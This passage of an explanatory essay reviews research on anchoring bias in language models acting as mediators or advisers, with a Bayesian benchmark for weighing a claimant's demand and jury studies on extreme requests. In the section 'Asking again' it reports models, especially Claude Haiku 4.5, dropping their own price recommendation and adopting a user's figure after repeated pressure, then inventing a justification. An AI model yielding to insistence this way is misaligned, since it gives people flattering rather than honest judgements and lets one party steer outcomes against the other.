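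Opus 4.8 may also stick to its own figures. Its final answer was on the side that helped the good cause 92% of the time when the first estimate in its reasoning was on that side, and 48% of the time when the first estimate was on the other side. Betley and colleagues think this is probably anchoring on the first estimate. It might just as well reflect a stable view of the quantity that shapes both numbers. For example, if the model assumes the crochet is dense, its first and final estimates will both be high.

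Betley and colleagues note, however, that recent models ignore hints planted in prompts often enough to make tests based on such hints less informative. Like a demand, a planted hint points to an answer without supporting it. Newer models may therefore be harder to move than those in the SynAnchors table, but nobody seems to have published an anchoring index for them on comparable questions.

### Experiments in which models did not move

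*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) reports an early experiment that found no anchoring in GPT-3. Because GPT-3 might simply recall the answers to well-known trivia questions, the researchers asked it to estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. In the simplest version, a line of code set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90), and the next line asked for the length of the string. The estimates averaged 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones.

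In another version, the number was the true length of a different string. Estimates were lower after large numbers (42.0) than after small ones (45.8), the reverse of anchoring, with an index of about −0.06. With 840 queries in each version, this probably wasn't chance. The reason may be that the numbers were not candidates for the answer. Setting one variable to 85 gives no information about the length of an unrelated string, and a model trained on a lot of code has seen many examples of this. A mediator who reads "the claimant seeks 240,000 euros", however, is looking at a possible answer to the question of how much should be paid.

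The pricing study *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) is closer to a commercial dispute, and its results are mixed. Five models each set the launch price of a new smartwatch 20 times after seeing a low number and 20 times after seeing a high one. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 had one of 0.06. The number had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta or Sonar, each of which gave a single price across all 40 runs.

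These three results should count against any claim that anchoring is universal in language models, but they don't show that the models are immune. Twenty identical answers contain little more information than one, and all of them concern a single product. Shops also tend to price such products at a few familiar points. If a model always answers with the nearest of these, an anchor might shift its estimate by a few dollars without changing its answer. The lack of variation suggests that the three models were very certain about the price, and in Owusu and Feldman's experiment, models that were certain moved least. The same models might behave differently with a quantity that has no usual price.

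When a number shifts a model's answer, the shift is nearly always towards the number. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared answers after high and low hints and found that only 11 of 162 differences went against the hints. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small open models with questions like the one about African countries in the United Nations. The number reliably affected the three largest, while the three smallest gave inconsistent results. Together with the SynAnchors table, this suggests that anchoring does not simply fade as models grow. A very weak model may fail to connect the number with the question at all.

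### Where the effect arises inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often around thirty in the small models researchers study. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the *internal state*, for every word fragment in the input. Anchoring must happen somewhere in this process, and if researchers could find where, a developer might be able to weaken it directly.

*Activation patching* tests which internal states matter for a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and saves the states, then runs it on a corrupted version of the prompt that changes the answer. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but restores one saved state, for one word at one layer. If the original answer returns, that state was important for it.

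Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. The states for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in layers before the middle of the model. Even there, they mattered no more than the states for the words that named the subject of the question. They call the effect shallow and suggest that better information elsewhere in the prompt could weaken it. Their suggestion is encouraging for mediation, where the file contains a lot of other information, but ten questions and one small model are weak evidence for it.

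Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a broader method called *circuit localization*, which looks for a small set of a model's components, or of the pathways between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. They gave four Llama and Qwen models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, again after a slot-machine sentence. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. Because nothing else changed, this comparison isolates the effect of the number, which the main comparison in the grading study does not.

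All four models moved towards the number on average. To find the responsible pathways, Owusu and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred the correct answer to the anchor, then ranked the pathways by their estimated contribution to the change in that preference. They then held the top-ranked pathways in the state they have without a number, while the rest of the model processed the number as usual. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, holding 5% of the pathways this way undid about 92% of a low number's effect.

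About two thirds of the top pathways for high numbers were also top pathways for low ones, so a fix for excessive demands might also work for very low counteroffers. These pathways were in the earlier layers in Llama models but in the middle and later layers in Qwen models. Huang and colleagues tried activation patching only on a Llama model, so their finding that anchoring is shallow may not apply more widely.

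The pathways also changed with further training. When Owusu and colleagues applied the ranking from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B to the base version, the top 5% of pathways undid only 29% of a low number's effect, compared with 92% in the instruction-tuned version. A developer who removed anchoring from one version of a model would have to check the next version again.

The same experiment casts some doubt on whether high numbers always have a larger effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the low number moved the average answer by 6.3% of the range of candidates and the high number by only 2.3%. The average answers of the other three models moved further after high numbers.

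These findings don't explain how a model comes to recommend 62,000 euros for a 40,000-euro loss. The models in these studies picked one of nine options without writing any reasons, whereas a mediator may be able to recommend any amount. The number of options also affected the result. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, high and low numbers both shifted answers in the expected direction on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

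### What this suggests for disputes

If certainty protects a model from a stated number, the number's influence should vary between items in a single case. The shelving buyer may claim 25,000 euros for replacement shelves, with an invoice, and a further sum for goodwill lost because customers saw the collapse. Almost any competent model will put nearly all its probability on 25,000 for the shelves. For the goodwill, it has no invoice, no market price and perhaps no similar case, so it may find 5,000 and 50,000 almost equally reasonable. The demand should influence the model most on items like this and compensation for distress, where the amount is largely a matter of judgement.

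This is an inference from trivia questions, and other evidence fits it only partly. In the grading study, the earlier score had the least effect on code reviews, which fits the inference because a grader can check many points against the code. But it had the most effect on factual answers, which a grader can also check. Evidence from real juries also goes against the inference. Diamond and colleagues found that lawyers' figures influenced juries less for pain and suffering than for better-documented losses. It is unknown whether a language model would discount an unsupported demand in the same way.

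An operator could find out where a model is uncertain by removing every demand and counteroffer from a file, running it many times, and measuring how much the recommended amount varies for each item. If the amount for the shelves stays within a few hundred euros but the amount for goodwill varies by tens of thousands, the goodwill item needs the closer check. A narrow range would not rule out error, because the model could give similar wrong amounts each time.

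A limited search found no published experiment that changes only the demand in submissions to an AI mediator, judge or arbitrator. In the closest study, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in controversial American criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions. Wu kept each case fixed but changed the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Emotional appeals sometimes made the verdict harsher, as they can with human jurors. The words a party chooses can therefore affect a simulated juror's decision, but these decisions were about guilt and severity, not a sum of money.

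It is hard to guess whether stated numbers would have a larger or smaller effect in a mediation than in the experiments above. The effect could be smaller because a mediator's file may contain fifty pages of evidence that narrow the range of sensible amounts, whereas a trivia prompt contains little besides a number and a question. But it could be larger because a demand, unlike a slot-machine number in a trivia prompt, is relevant to the question. It is in the right currency, refers to the amount the model has to set and may appear several times in the file. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by changing only the claimed amounts in the real cases used in the AgentMediation simulation.

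## When a demand is evidence and when it is only an anchor

A number from a slot machine has nothing to do with how much a pelican weighs, so an estimate of the weight shouldn't move towards it at all. A demand is harder to judge, because the claimant usually knows something about the loss. A mediator may lose information by ignoring the demand completely, but following it too far lets the claimant decide the amount. We therefore need some idea of how far the demand should have moved the recommendation before we can call its effect a bias.

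### Reasons for and against following a demand

The best reason to give a demand some weight is that the claimant may know the loss better than anyone. The buyer of the collapsed shelving knows what stood on the shelves and which regular customers have stayed away since. Some of this will never reach the file, because proving it would cost more than it is worth. In a small dispute, the amount the buyer asks for may be the only sign of these unproven losses.

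A demand can also show what a party cares about. If the buyer asks for 20,000 euros and new shelves before Christmas, speed probably matters more to them than money. This helps a mediator choose the terms, even if it reveals little about the size of the loss. The demand may also suggest the least the buyer would accept, but parties exaggerate. A mediator who offers more to whoever seems hardest to satisfy rewards stubbornness.

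In many legal systems, the demand also caps the award. The German and French codes of civil procedure both contain this rule, called *ne ultra petita* ("not beyond what is sought"). US federal courts apply it only to default judgments, which they enter when a defendant fails to respond. Under the rule, a court that values the loss at 40,000 euros must award 30,000 if the buyer asks for 30,000. If the buyer asks for 60,000 or 240,000, the court should still award 40,000.

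An AI arbitrator that applied this cap perfectly would have an anchoring index of 1 between two demands below its own valuation, and 0 between two demands above it. A test for anchoring should therefore use two demands above the blind estimate. The cap doesn't bind a mediator, but a supplier has little reason to pay more in a settlement than a court could order.

The cap also gives honest claimants a reason to aim high, since they lose money by asking for too little but may lose nothing by asking for too much. Where court fees rise with the amount claimed, as they do in Germany, an inflated demand costs more to file, so a high demand there is probably slightly better evidence.

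One can argue against following a demand because the claimant chooses it to influence the result. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) discusses how people's trust in what others tell them depends on the speaker's competence and motives. A claimant often knows a lot about the loss but has an obvious motive to overstate it. People seem to handle this kind of advice fairly sensibly. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which the weight people gave to advice was best described by a Bayesian model that includes inferences about the adviser's mind.

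Demands also become less informative as mediators rely on them more. If claimants learn that each extra euro demanded adds ten cents to the recommendation, they will all ask for more, and the size of a demand will depend less on the loss and more on the claimant's boldness.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayesian reasoning combines an existing estimate with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the facts put the loss at *m*, with variance *s*². The standard deviation *s* measures how uncertain the facts leave the loss. Suppose also that a typical demand equals the true loss plus an expected inflation *b*, plus noise with variance *t*². Subtracting *b* from the demand then gives a second estimate of the loss. If both errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the best combined estimate differs from *m* by:

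right shift = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²) × (demand − *b* − *m*)

For the shelving, let *m* be 40,000 euros, *s* 10,000, *t* 30,000 and *b* 20,000. The fraction is 100 million ÷ (100 million + 900 million), or 0.10. A demand of 60,000 should then leave the mediator's estimate unchanged, because it is what a mediator would expect from a buyer who had lost 40,000 (60,000 − 20,000 − 40,000 = 0).

A demand of 100,000 should raise the estimate by 4,000, and a demand of 40,000 should lower it by 2,000. The reduction is hard on an honest buyer who asks for exactly what they lost and gets less because other buyers exaggerate.

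Anchoring is movement beyond this benchmark. Suppose a model recommends 40,000 euros when the buyer demands 60,000, and 52,000 when the buyer demands 100,000. The recommendation rises by 12,000 when the demand rises by 40,000, so the anchoring index is 0.30. The benchmark index is 0.10, so 4,000 of the extra 12,000 euros is a reasonable response to the demand and the other 8,000 is anchoring. A positive index alone does not prove bias, and a model with an index of zero may be ignoring useful evidence.

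In the original shelving example, with demands of 60,000 and 240,000, most of the movement is almost certainly anchoring, even though the index of 0.10 matches the benchmark on these assumptions. The assumptions don't fit a demand of 240,000. They imply that about two thirds of demands should fall within 32,000 euros of 60,000, and 240,000 is nearly six standard deviations away. This buyer has almost certainly inflated the claim by far more than 20,000, so the right shift is much smaller than the formula's 18,000.

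The right weight also differs between items in the same claim. If an invoice fixes the price of the new shelves to within about 500 euros, demanding an extra 10,000 for them should add only three euros to the mediator's estimate. If the facts leave the value of the lost goodwill uncertain by 30,000, the weight rises to 0.50. Owusu and Feldman's finding that models move less when they are more certain therefore matches the benchmark for an informative number, but a slot-machine number should have no effect at any level of certainty.

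The values of *s*, *t* and *b* used here are invented. An operator with many past cases could estimate *b* and *t* by comparing what claimants demanded with the losses they later proved. Without such data, reasonable people could disagree about *t*, and therefore about how much of a model's movement is bias.

### Whether models respond to where a number comes from

Researchers can avoid this disagreement by using questions on which the right weight is obvious. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, anchoring questions about real facts and about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the real facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring study made little difference.

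Bose points out that adopting the anchor, which gives an index near 1, may have been rational because the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. The benchmark agrees in both cases, provided the model has some reason to think the number is informative. The right weight is zero when *s* is zero and close to 1 when *s* is very large compared with *t*. Most disputes fall between these extremes because the file narrows the range of possible losses without settling the amount. Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge.

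*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) held the number constant and changed only its stated source. The test used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, each with a low number (the true answer divided by 1.5) and a high number (the true answer multiplied by 1.5). In one version the model read that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other that it came from a reliable reference source.

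Jhang calculated the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, so the same percentage change counts equally for large and small quantities. *Selectivity* is the index for the "reliable" number minus the index for the random one. High selectivity means a model follows numbers much more closely when they appear to come from a good source.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" number | Selectivity (95% interval) |
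|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.85 to 0.04) |

(Rounding and a few missing answers explain the small mismatches between columns.)

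These results add anchoring indices for current models, which the original SynAnchors study lacked, and they are encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini barely moved towards random numbers, as the benchmark requires. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support any conclusion. The selectivity results are only descriptive, because none of the study's preregistered confirmatory tests covered them.

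Low selectivity is not necessarily a fault. Every number from a source the prompt called reliable was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, so a model that knew the answer was right to ignore it. Gemini may have done this at high reasoning effort, since it already knew most of the answers on a small pilot set. But GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well on the pilot and still moved a good part of the way towards the wrong numbers when the prompt called their source reliable. This suggests that a claimant in a dispute might gain more from making a figure look authoritative than from simply stating it.

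A demand fits neither of Jhang's labels, because it comes from someone well informed but with an interest in the outcome. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, studied whether models discount claims from such sources. According to a summary on the website AI Paper Notes, the models behaved much like people in controlled tests. On sponsored YouTube videos, however, the correlation that measured their vigilance fell below 0.2, and a simple change to the prompt raised it only to 0.31. A long submission full of facts and argument is probably more like a sponsored video than a controlled test.

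### Asking for several estimates

Jhang mainly asked whether a model becomes less biased when it gives several estimates instead of one. The model wrote five estimates in a single answer and gave them weights that added up to 1, and the experimenter took the weighted average. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

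The results don't support this as a general remedy for anchoring, though a model that has to consider several amounts might plausibly rely less on the one it is shown. The index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, and both changes were well within the margin of error. The index hardly changed in the stronger models, which had almost no anchoring to remove.

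Asking for five estimates also made Gemini at high reasoning effort follow the "reliable" numbers more, raising that index from 0.01 to 0.16. Its selectivity therefore improved, although those numbers were wrong. The method may have done so little because the five estimates are not independent. The model writes them one after another, so an anchor that affects the first can affect the rest.

In a follow-up, Jhang tested four models without extended reasoning on problems that required Bayes' rule. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they gave one number, 10.5 when they gave five weighted estimates, and 0.8 when the prompt told them to write out the arithmetic. These problems supplied all the necessary probabilities, which a real dispute does not. Still, an operator who wants a model to apply something like the Bayesian benchmark should probably ask for the calculation rather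 than several weighted estimates.

### Meaningful numbers in pain-and-suffering awards

The benchmark is hardest to apply to pain and suffering, which has no market price. In *From Meaning to Money*, Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018) asked 154 students to set an award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. The defendant was liable and had already paid the economic losses. Most participants first had to say whether the award should be above or below a stated number, and a control group skipped this question.

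Participants saw one of two numbers, $50,000 or $1.5 million. Some read that it was the cost of renovating the courtroom, which Hans and colleagues treated as a meaningless anchor. The others read that it was a median income, annual for $50,000 and lifetime for $1.5 million.

| What the number described | Mean award after $50,000 | Mean award after $1.5 million | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
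| Courtroom renovations | $80,117 | $350,567 | 0.19 |
| Median income | $78,483 | $552,433 | 0.33 |

The meaningful number appears to have influenced awards more, but the evidence is weak. The mean awards of $552,433 and $350,567 did not differ significantly, because awards varied enormously within each group. The expected interaction between the number's size and its meaning became significant only after Hans and colleagues controlled for factors such as participants' views of the plaintiff and defendant. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.09) when they transformed the awards to reduce the influence of the largest ones.

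Hans and colleagues suggest that courts could help jurors by giving them meaningful numbers. This may make awards easier to set, but a number can be meaningful without being evidence. An income of $50,000 a year for 30 years is the same as a lifetime income of $1.5 million, and neither figure measures how much the plaintiff suffered. Yet the average award was seven times as high when the question included the lifetime figure. A lawyer who can choose which figure to mention can therefore strongly influence the award, and a model that relies on any figure with a sensible label could have the same weakness.

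### Three hard cases

Suppose the buyer demands 60,000 euros, made up of 25,000 for new shelves, 10,000 for broken stock and 25,000 for lost goodwill, and attaches an invoice for the shelves. The invoice is evidence, and the model should use it when estimating the loss. But once the model has weighed each item, the total adds no information, because it is only the sum of the items. Treating it as further evidence would count the invoice twice and break the formula's assumption that the two errors are independent.

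The goodwill item is still a bare demand, even though it sits beside a documented one. Breaking a figure into parts can also change its effect without adding information. Hans and colleagues cite an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Brian Bornstein in which equivalent requests for $10 an hour and $7,300 a month had opposite effects on awards. A careful mediator would convert every rate into a total before judging whether the demand was reasonable.

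**A demand copied from a similar verdict.** If a court awarded another shop 59,000 euros for collapsed shelving, that verdict is some evidence of what the buyer's claim is worth. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the cases are and how the buyer found the verdict. Suppose courts have decided 20 comparable cases, with an average award of 40,000 euros and a standard deviation of 10,000. If the awards follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 will typically be about 59,000. A buyer who searches all 20 and cites only the highest is reporting a real award, but it is far too high as an estimate of the claim's value. If the model can find all 20 verdicts, it should rely on their average, and the demand then adds no further evidence. Even that average may be somewhat high if demands pulled up the earlier awards.

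Suppose the buyer asks for 100,000 euros without giving reasons. On the original assumptions, this should add 4,000 to the estimate, but a round figure suggests that the buyer didn't calculate it. If *t* is 60,000 instead of 30,000, the demand should add only about 1,100. The missing reasons may matter more than the roundness, because a shop that had lost 100,000 euros would normally have stock records or sales figures showing the loss. If the buyer doesn't explain why these are missing, a mediator might reasonably lower the estimate instead of raising it.

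This reasoning works less well for pain and suffering. A claimant has no record, like a sales ledger, that shows what the pain is worth, and jurors also tend to choose round numbers when they set damages. A round demand for pain may therefore be an honest estimate, and its roundness is not much of a reason to discount it.

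## What happens when the demand is extreme

A demand for 240,000 euros over the collapsed shelving deserves very little weight under the Bayesian benchmark, but real readers may respond differently. The recommendation could keep rising with the demand, however large the demand gets. The demand's effect could instead level off and then fade, so that a demand for a million euros leaves the recommendation close to the blind estimate. Or the reader could stop trusting the buyer, doubt the rest of the submission, and recommend less than the facts alone would have justified.

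The difference matters to a claimant deciding what to ask for. An absurd demand neither helps nor hurts the claimant if its pull only fades, but making one is risky if such demands backfire.

### Juries and very large requests

In a 2016 experiment, Campbell, Chao and colleagues tested whether an outrageous request makes a plaintiff less credible. Mock jurors followed a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain. The defence either ignored the figure, attacked it as outrageous and argued that the whole case was therefore not credible, or suggested that any award should be only $50,000. The jurors decided both liability and damages, and a computer combined their individual decisions into simulated juries of twelve.

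The larger request greatly increased awards and slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning. Overall, it gave the case a much higher expected value (the chance of winning multiplied by the average award), which is what matters to a plaintiff. None of the three replies did much to counter the $5 million request. The choice of reply mattered more against the $250,000 request, and suggesting a low figure did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, an effect many defence lawyers fear.

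*Anchors Away* (Magnus and Funderburg, 2026) reports that when the defence named a low figure, awards were 43% lower than when it ignored the demand and 76% lower than when it attacked the demand without naming a figure. The paper doesn't specify which demand these percentages apply to. If both percentages are right, attacking the demand without naming a figure led to awards more than twice as high as ignoring it, perhaps because an attack repeats the number.

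A companion experiment suggests how much credibility a plaintiff can lose and still gain from a large request. Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017), in *Time Is Money*, showed 732 people a 40-minute video of a similar trial. According to Behrens, Silverman and Appel (2021), in *Summation Anchoring*, the mean award was $473,489 when the plaintiff named no figure and $1.9 million when the plaintiff asked for $5 million. With an award four times as large, the chance of winning would have to fall by three quarters to cancel the gain. Some jurors also heard that the plaintiff faced 4,979,520 minutes of pain, which comes to about $5 million at a dollar a minute. Arguments of this kind barely changed the awards but raised the plaintiff's win rate by about 10%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such arguments may let a plaintiff explain where a large request comes from. If so, showing a simple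 calculation may be enough to offset the credibility lost by asking for a huge sum.

The effect of even higher demands is less clear. Chapman and Bornstein tested requests from $100 to $1 billion, and even the most absurd ones pulled verdicts towards them. But Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* (2013) describes an experiment by Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler in which mock jurors awarded more after a request for $15 million than after one for $1.5 million, but reacted against a request for $25 million as overreaching. Campbell and colleagues doubt that result because the $5 million request in the 2016 experiment was so hard to rebut. This is a weak reason, because the 2016 experiment compared only two requests, and awards that rise between $250,000 and $5 million could still fall at higher requests.

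John Campbell later tested low, medium and high requests in a range of scenarios based on real cases, including an asphalt burn and a dropped shopping cart. *Damages*, a post on the law firm Holland & Hart's blog, summarises the results. In some scenarios a higher request produced a lower award, and in one it cut the win rate by 10%. More often, a higher request raised the award, but the award was a smaller share of the request. In one case, jurors awarded 65% of the low request and 56% of the high one. If the high request was twice the low one, the plaintiff still gained 47 cents for each extra dollar requested.

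*Jury Economics*, by the trial consultants O'Toole and Boully, offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In their experience, outrageous requests backfire mainly when the defendant has a reasonable case on liability, because annoyed jurors can then act on their annoyance. They describe a mock trial in which the defendant admitted liability and the plaintiff asked for $175 million for broken bones and a mild brain injury. Although 83% of the jurors thought this was too much, all three juries awarded more than $40 million. The mock trial had no comparison group with a smaller request, so it can't show how much the $175 million request added to the awards. But the explanation fits the 2016 experiment, where the jurors decided liability and the large request slightly hurt the plaintiff on that question.

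### A pricing adviser and an absurd suggestion

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from a study of T-shirt pricing. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and read a product brief for a shirt meant to be a premium basic. The shirt cost $12 to make, and the brief listed the usual prices for fast fashion ($10 to $35), premium basics ($40 to $95) and luxury basics ($100 to $180). When no price was suggested, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

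The experimenters then added one sentence to the brief, saying that someone had recommended a certain price. The source was an intern, a colleague, a manager, an unnamed consulting firm, McKinsey, a previous analysis or another language model. The prices ran from $10, which is below cost, to $1,000. The experimenters adjusted the mid-range prices slightly for each model to match its usual answers.

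| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Mean change, Claude | Mean change, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

In both models, the anchor's effect rises, peaks and then fades as the suggested price increases. GPT's recommendation went up by nearly $18 when someone suggested $90, but by less than $6 when someone suggested $1,000. Neither model went below its usual price in response to the absurd suggestion. An anchoring index calculated only from the two highest prices would be slightly negative for both models, and a tester might wrongly conclude that they were immune to anchors. Anyone testing a mediator should therefore include moderate demands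 as well as extreme ones.

The source of the suggestion also mattered for Claude, though mostly when the price was believable. When the suggestion was $78, Claude moved $8.46 if it came from McKinsey and $5.17 if it came from an intern. At $160, the difference between the two was under 30 cents. GPT moved about $11 towards $70 whoever suggested it, and at $160 it moved slightly further for the intern than for McKinsey.

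### Asking again

The results changed when the user suggested a price after the model had already answered. The user asked whether the model was sure, then gave the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated it up to four more times, each time more assertively.

After one challenge, Claude adopted the suggested figure in 97.5% of conversations when it was $78, 64% when it was $100, and 13% when it was $160. After all five challenges, the share for $160 had risen to 83%. GPT adopted the suggested figures much less often. After all five challenges, it had adopted $90 in 11% of conversations and had never adopted $10 or $160. Neither model adopted $1,000 in any conversation.

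Claude also resisted low prices more than high ones. In conversations where it had not given way at the first challenge, it was still refusing at the end 87% of the time when the suggested price was $10, but only 19% of the time when it was $160. This matches Owusu and Feldman's finding that high numbers have more effect than low ones, but the brief is the more likely cause. The $10 price is harder to defend than the $160 one, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat them as equally indefensible. A shirt that costs $12 and sells for $10 loses money on every sale, whereas $160 falls within the brief's price range for luxury basics.

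In one of the published conversations, Claude first recommended $48, calling it a competitive price for a premium basic. When the user said that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended exactly $160 and explained that the cotton, the certification and the guarantee made the shirt a luxury product. Claude had used the same facts to put the shirt in a more expensive category, but there was no category that would fit a price of $1,000.

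The same could happen with a settlement. An extreme demand may be most dangerous when the file mentions a type of loss that would make the demand look normal. Nothing in the shelving file supports a bare demand for 240,000 euros. But if the file mentions that the buyer once hoped to open a second shop, a model under pressure could count that shop's profits as part of the loss and write a fluent justification for a much larger sum.

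### How far the pricing results apply to a mediator

A pricing adviser and an AI mediator both read documents that allow a range of defensible amounts, and both have to name one. That makes the T-shirt a better comparison than a trivia question, but the people suggesting the numbers are in different positions. A manager who suggests $160 is on the same side as the adviser, may know things about the brand that the brief leaves out, and is entitled to choose a bold price. An adviser who gives way to the manager may be giving poor advice, but may also be deferring to the person who makes the decision. A claimant has no such authority over the mediator, and whatever the mediator concedes to the claimant comes from the respondent. A model might therefore give a claimant's number less weight than an intern's. We can't tell from the experiment, because none of its seven sources had an opponent.

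The brief also made absurd prices easy to recognise, since it listed the normal range for every category, which few dispute files do. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tried vaguer briefs, which replaced exact costs with ranges or left out the profit target, and the models' responses hardly changed. But they tried these briefs only with suggestions within about 20% of the models' usual prices, and the briefs still included the price categories. The vaguer briefs also barely increased the spread of the models' unprompted answers, so they did little to reproduce the uncertainty involved in valuing lost goodwill.

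Both models are small, cheap versions, and an operator might use something stronger. The experimenters also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were somewhat unreliable. It showed little or no consistent response to the suggestions, so the results from the two remaining models may make anchoring look more common than it is.

Repeated pressure matters only in some forms of mediation. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties never see the draft award, so a claimant can't keep asking whether the model is sure. A mediator that announces a figure in a chat and invites comments is much more vulnerable to this pressure, although the respondent could push just as hard the other way.

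### The demand that pays best

Let *x* be the overshoot, the amount by which a demand exceeds the model's blind estimate. If the demand adds a constant share *c* of the overshoot to the recommendation, the claimant gains *c*·*x*. There is then no best demand, because each extra euro demanded raises the recommendation by the same amount.

In real courts, awards can appear to rise by a constant share of the amount claimed. In the fatal negligence cases analysed in *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?*, a straight line fitted to the data gives a baseline award of about 24,000 euros plus nearly seven cents for each euro claimed. However, families with stronger cases probably claim more, which would produce an upward slope even if judges ignored the amounts claimed. Fitting a straight line also assumes that each extra euro claimed adds the same amount to the award, without testing whether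 it does.

To describe a pull that fades, multiply the constant share by a factor that shrinks as the demand becomes less believable:

pull = *a*·*x*·exp(−*x*/*k*)

Here *a* is the share that a very small overshoot would add, and *k* sets how quickly belief runs out. The factor exp(−*x*/*k*) is 1 when there is no overshoot, 0.37 when the overshoot equals *k*, and 0.14 when it is twice *k*. The slope of the curve is

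*a*·exp(−*x*/*k*)·(1 − *x*/*k*)

This is positive while *x* is below *k*, zero at *x* = *k* and negative above it. The best overshoot is therefore *k*, which gains the claimant *a*·*k*/*e*, or about 0.37·*a*·*k*.

Suppose the blind estimate for the shelving is 40,000 euros, *a* is 0.30 and *k* is 60,000. The value of *a* is close to the anchoring indices of the stronger models on trivia questions, while *k* is invented.

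| Demand | Added if the share stays at 30% | Added if the pull fades |
|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | €6,000 | €4,300 |
| €100,000 | €18,000 | €6,600 |
| €160,000 | €36,000 | €4,900 |
| €240,000 | €60,000 | €2,100 |
| €1,000,000 | €288,000 | less than €1 |

If the pull fades as the demand grows more extreme, the buyer should ask for 100,000 euros and can expect a recommendation of about 46,600. Asking for a million would gain nothing. The buyer doesn't need to know *k* precisely, because the curve is fairly flat near the top. An overshoot of half the ideal size gets 82% of the greatest possible gain, and one of twice the ideal size gets 74%.

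A model that ignores absurd demands only partly helps the supplier, because a buyer who exaggerates moderately still gets a better result. A test with an absurd demand would miss this and make the model look sensible.

If a large demand also makes the model less likely to find the supplier at fault, the best overshoot is less than *k*. At *k*, asking for slightly more adds nothing to the amount but still reduces the chance of getting it. The best overshoot probably also varies between items. Inflated figures should lose credibility quickly for shelves with an invoice and slowly for lost goodwill, which gives a calculating buyer a reason to put most of the exaggeration into the goodwill.

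The T-shirt data allow a rough check of the formula. Fitting it to GPT's changes at $70 and $90 gives a *k* of about $41 and a best suggestion of about $98. The formula then predicts a change of $10 at $160, where the real change was $12.74, so it describes the hump reasonably well. At $1,000 it predicts almost no change, but GPT's answer still changed by $5.55, so absurd numbers seem to keep a little more influence than the formula predicts. The formula also only describes a shape, and a different curve with a slower decline would put the best demand somewhere else.

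### Extreme positions without a number

Many parties take an extreme position without naming a sum, as when a supplier denies all responsibility or a parent demands sole custody. Some of these positions still imply a number. Sole custody means 14 nights out of every 14, so a tester could compare it with a request for nine nights. If the model recommended eight nights after the demand for sole custody and seven after the request for nine, the anchoring index would be 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20.

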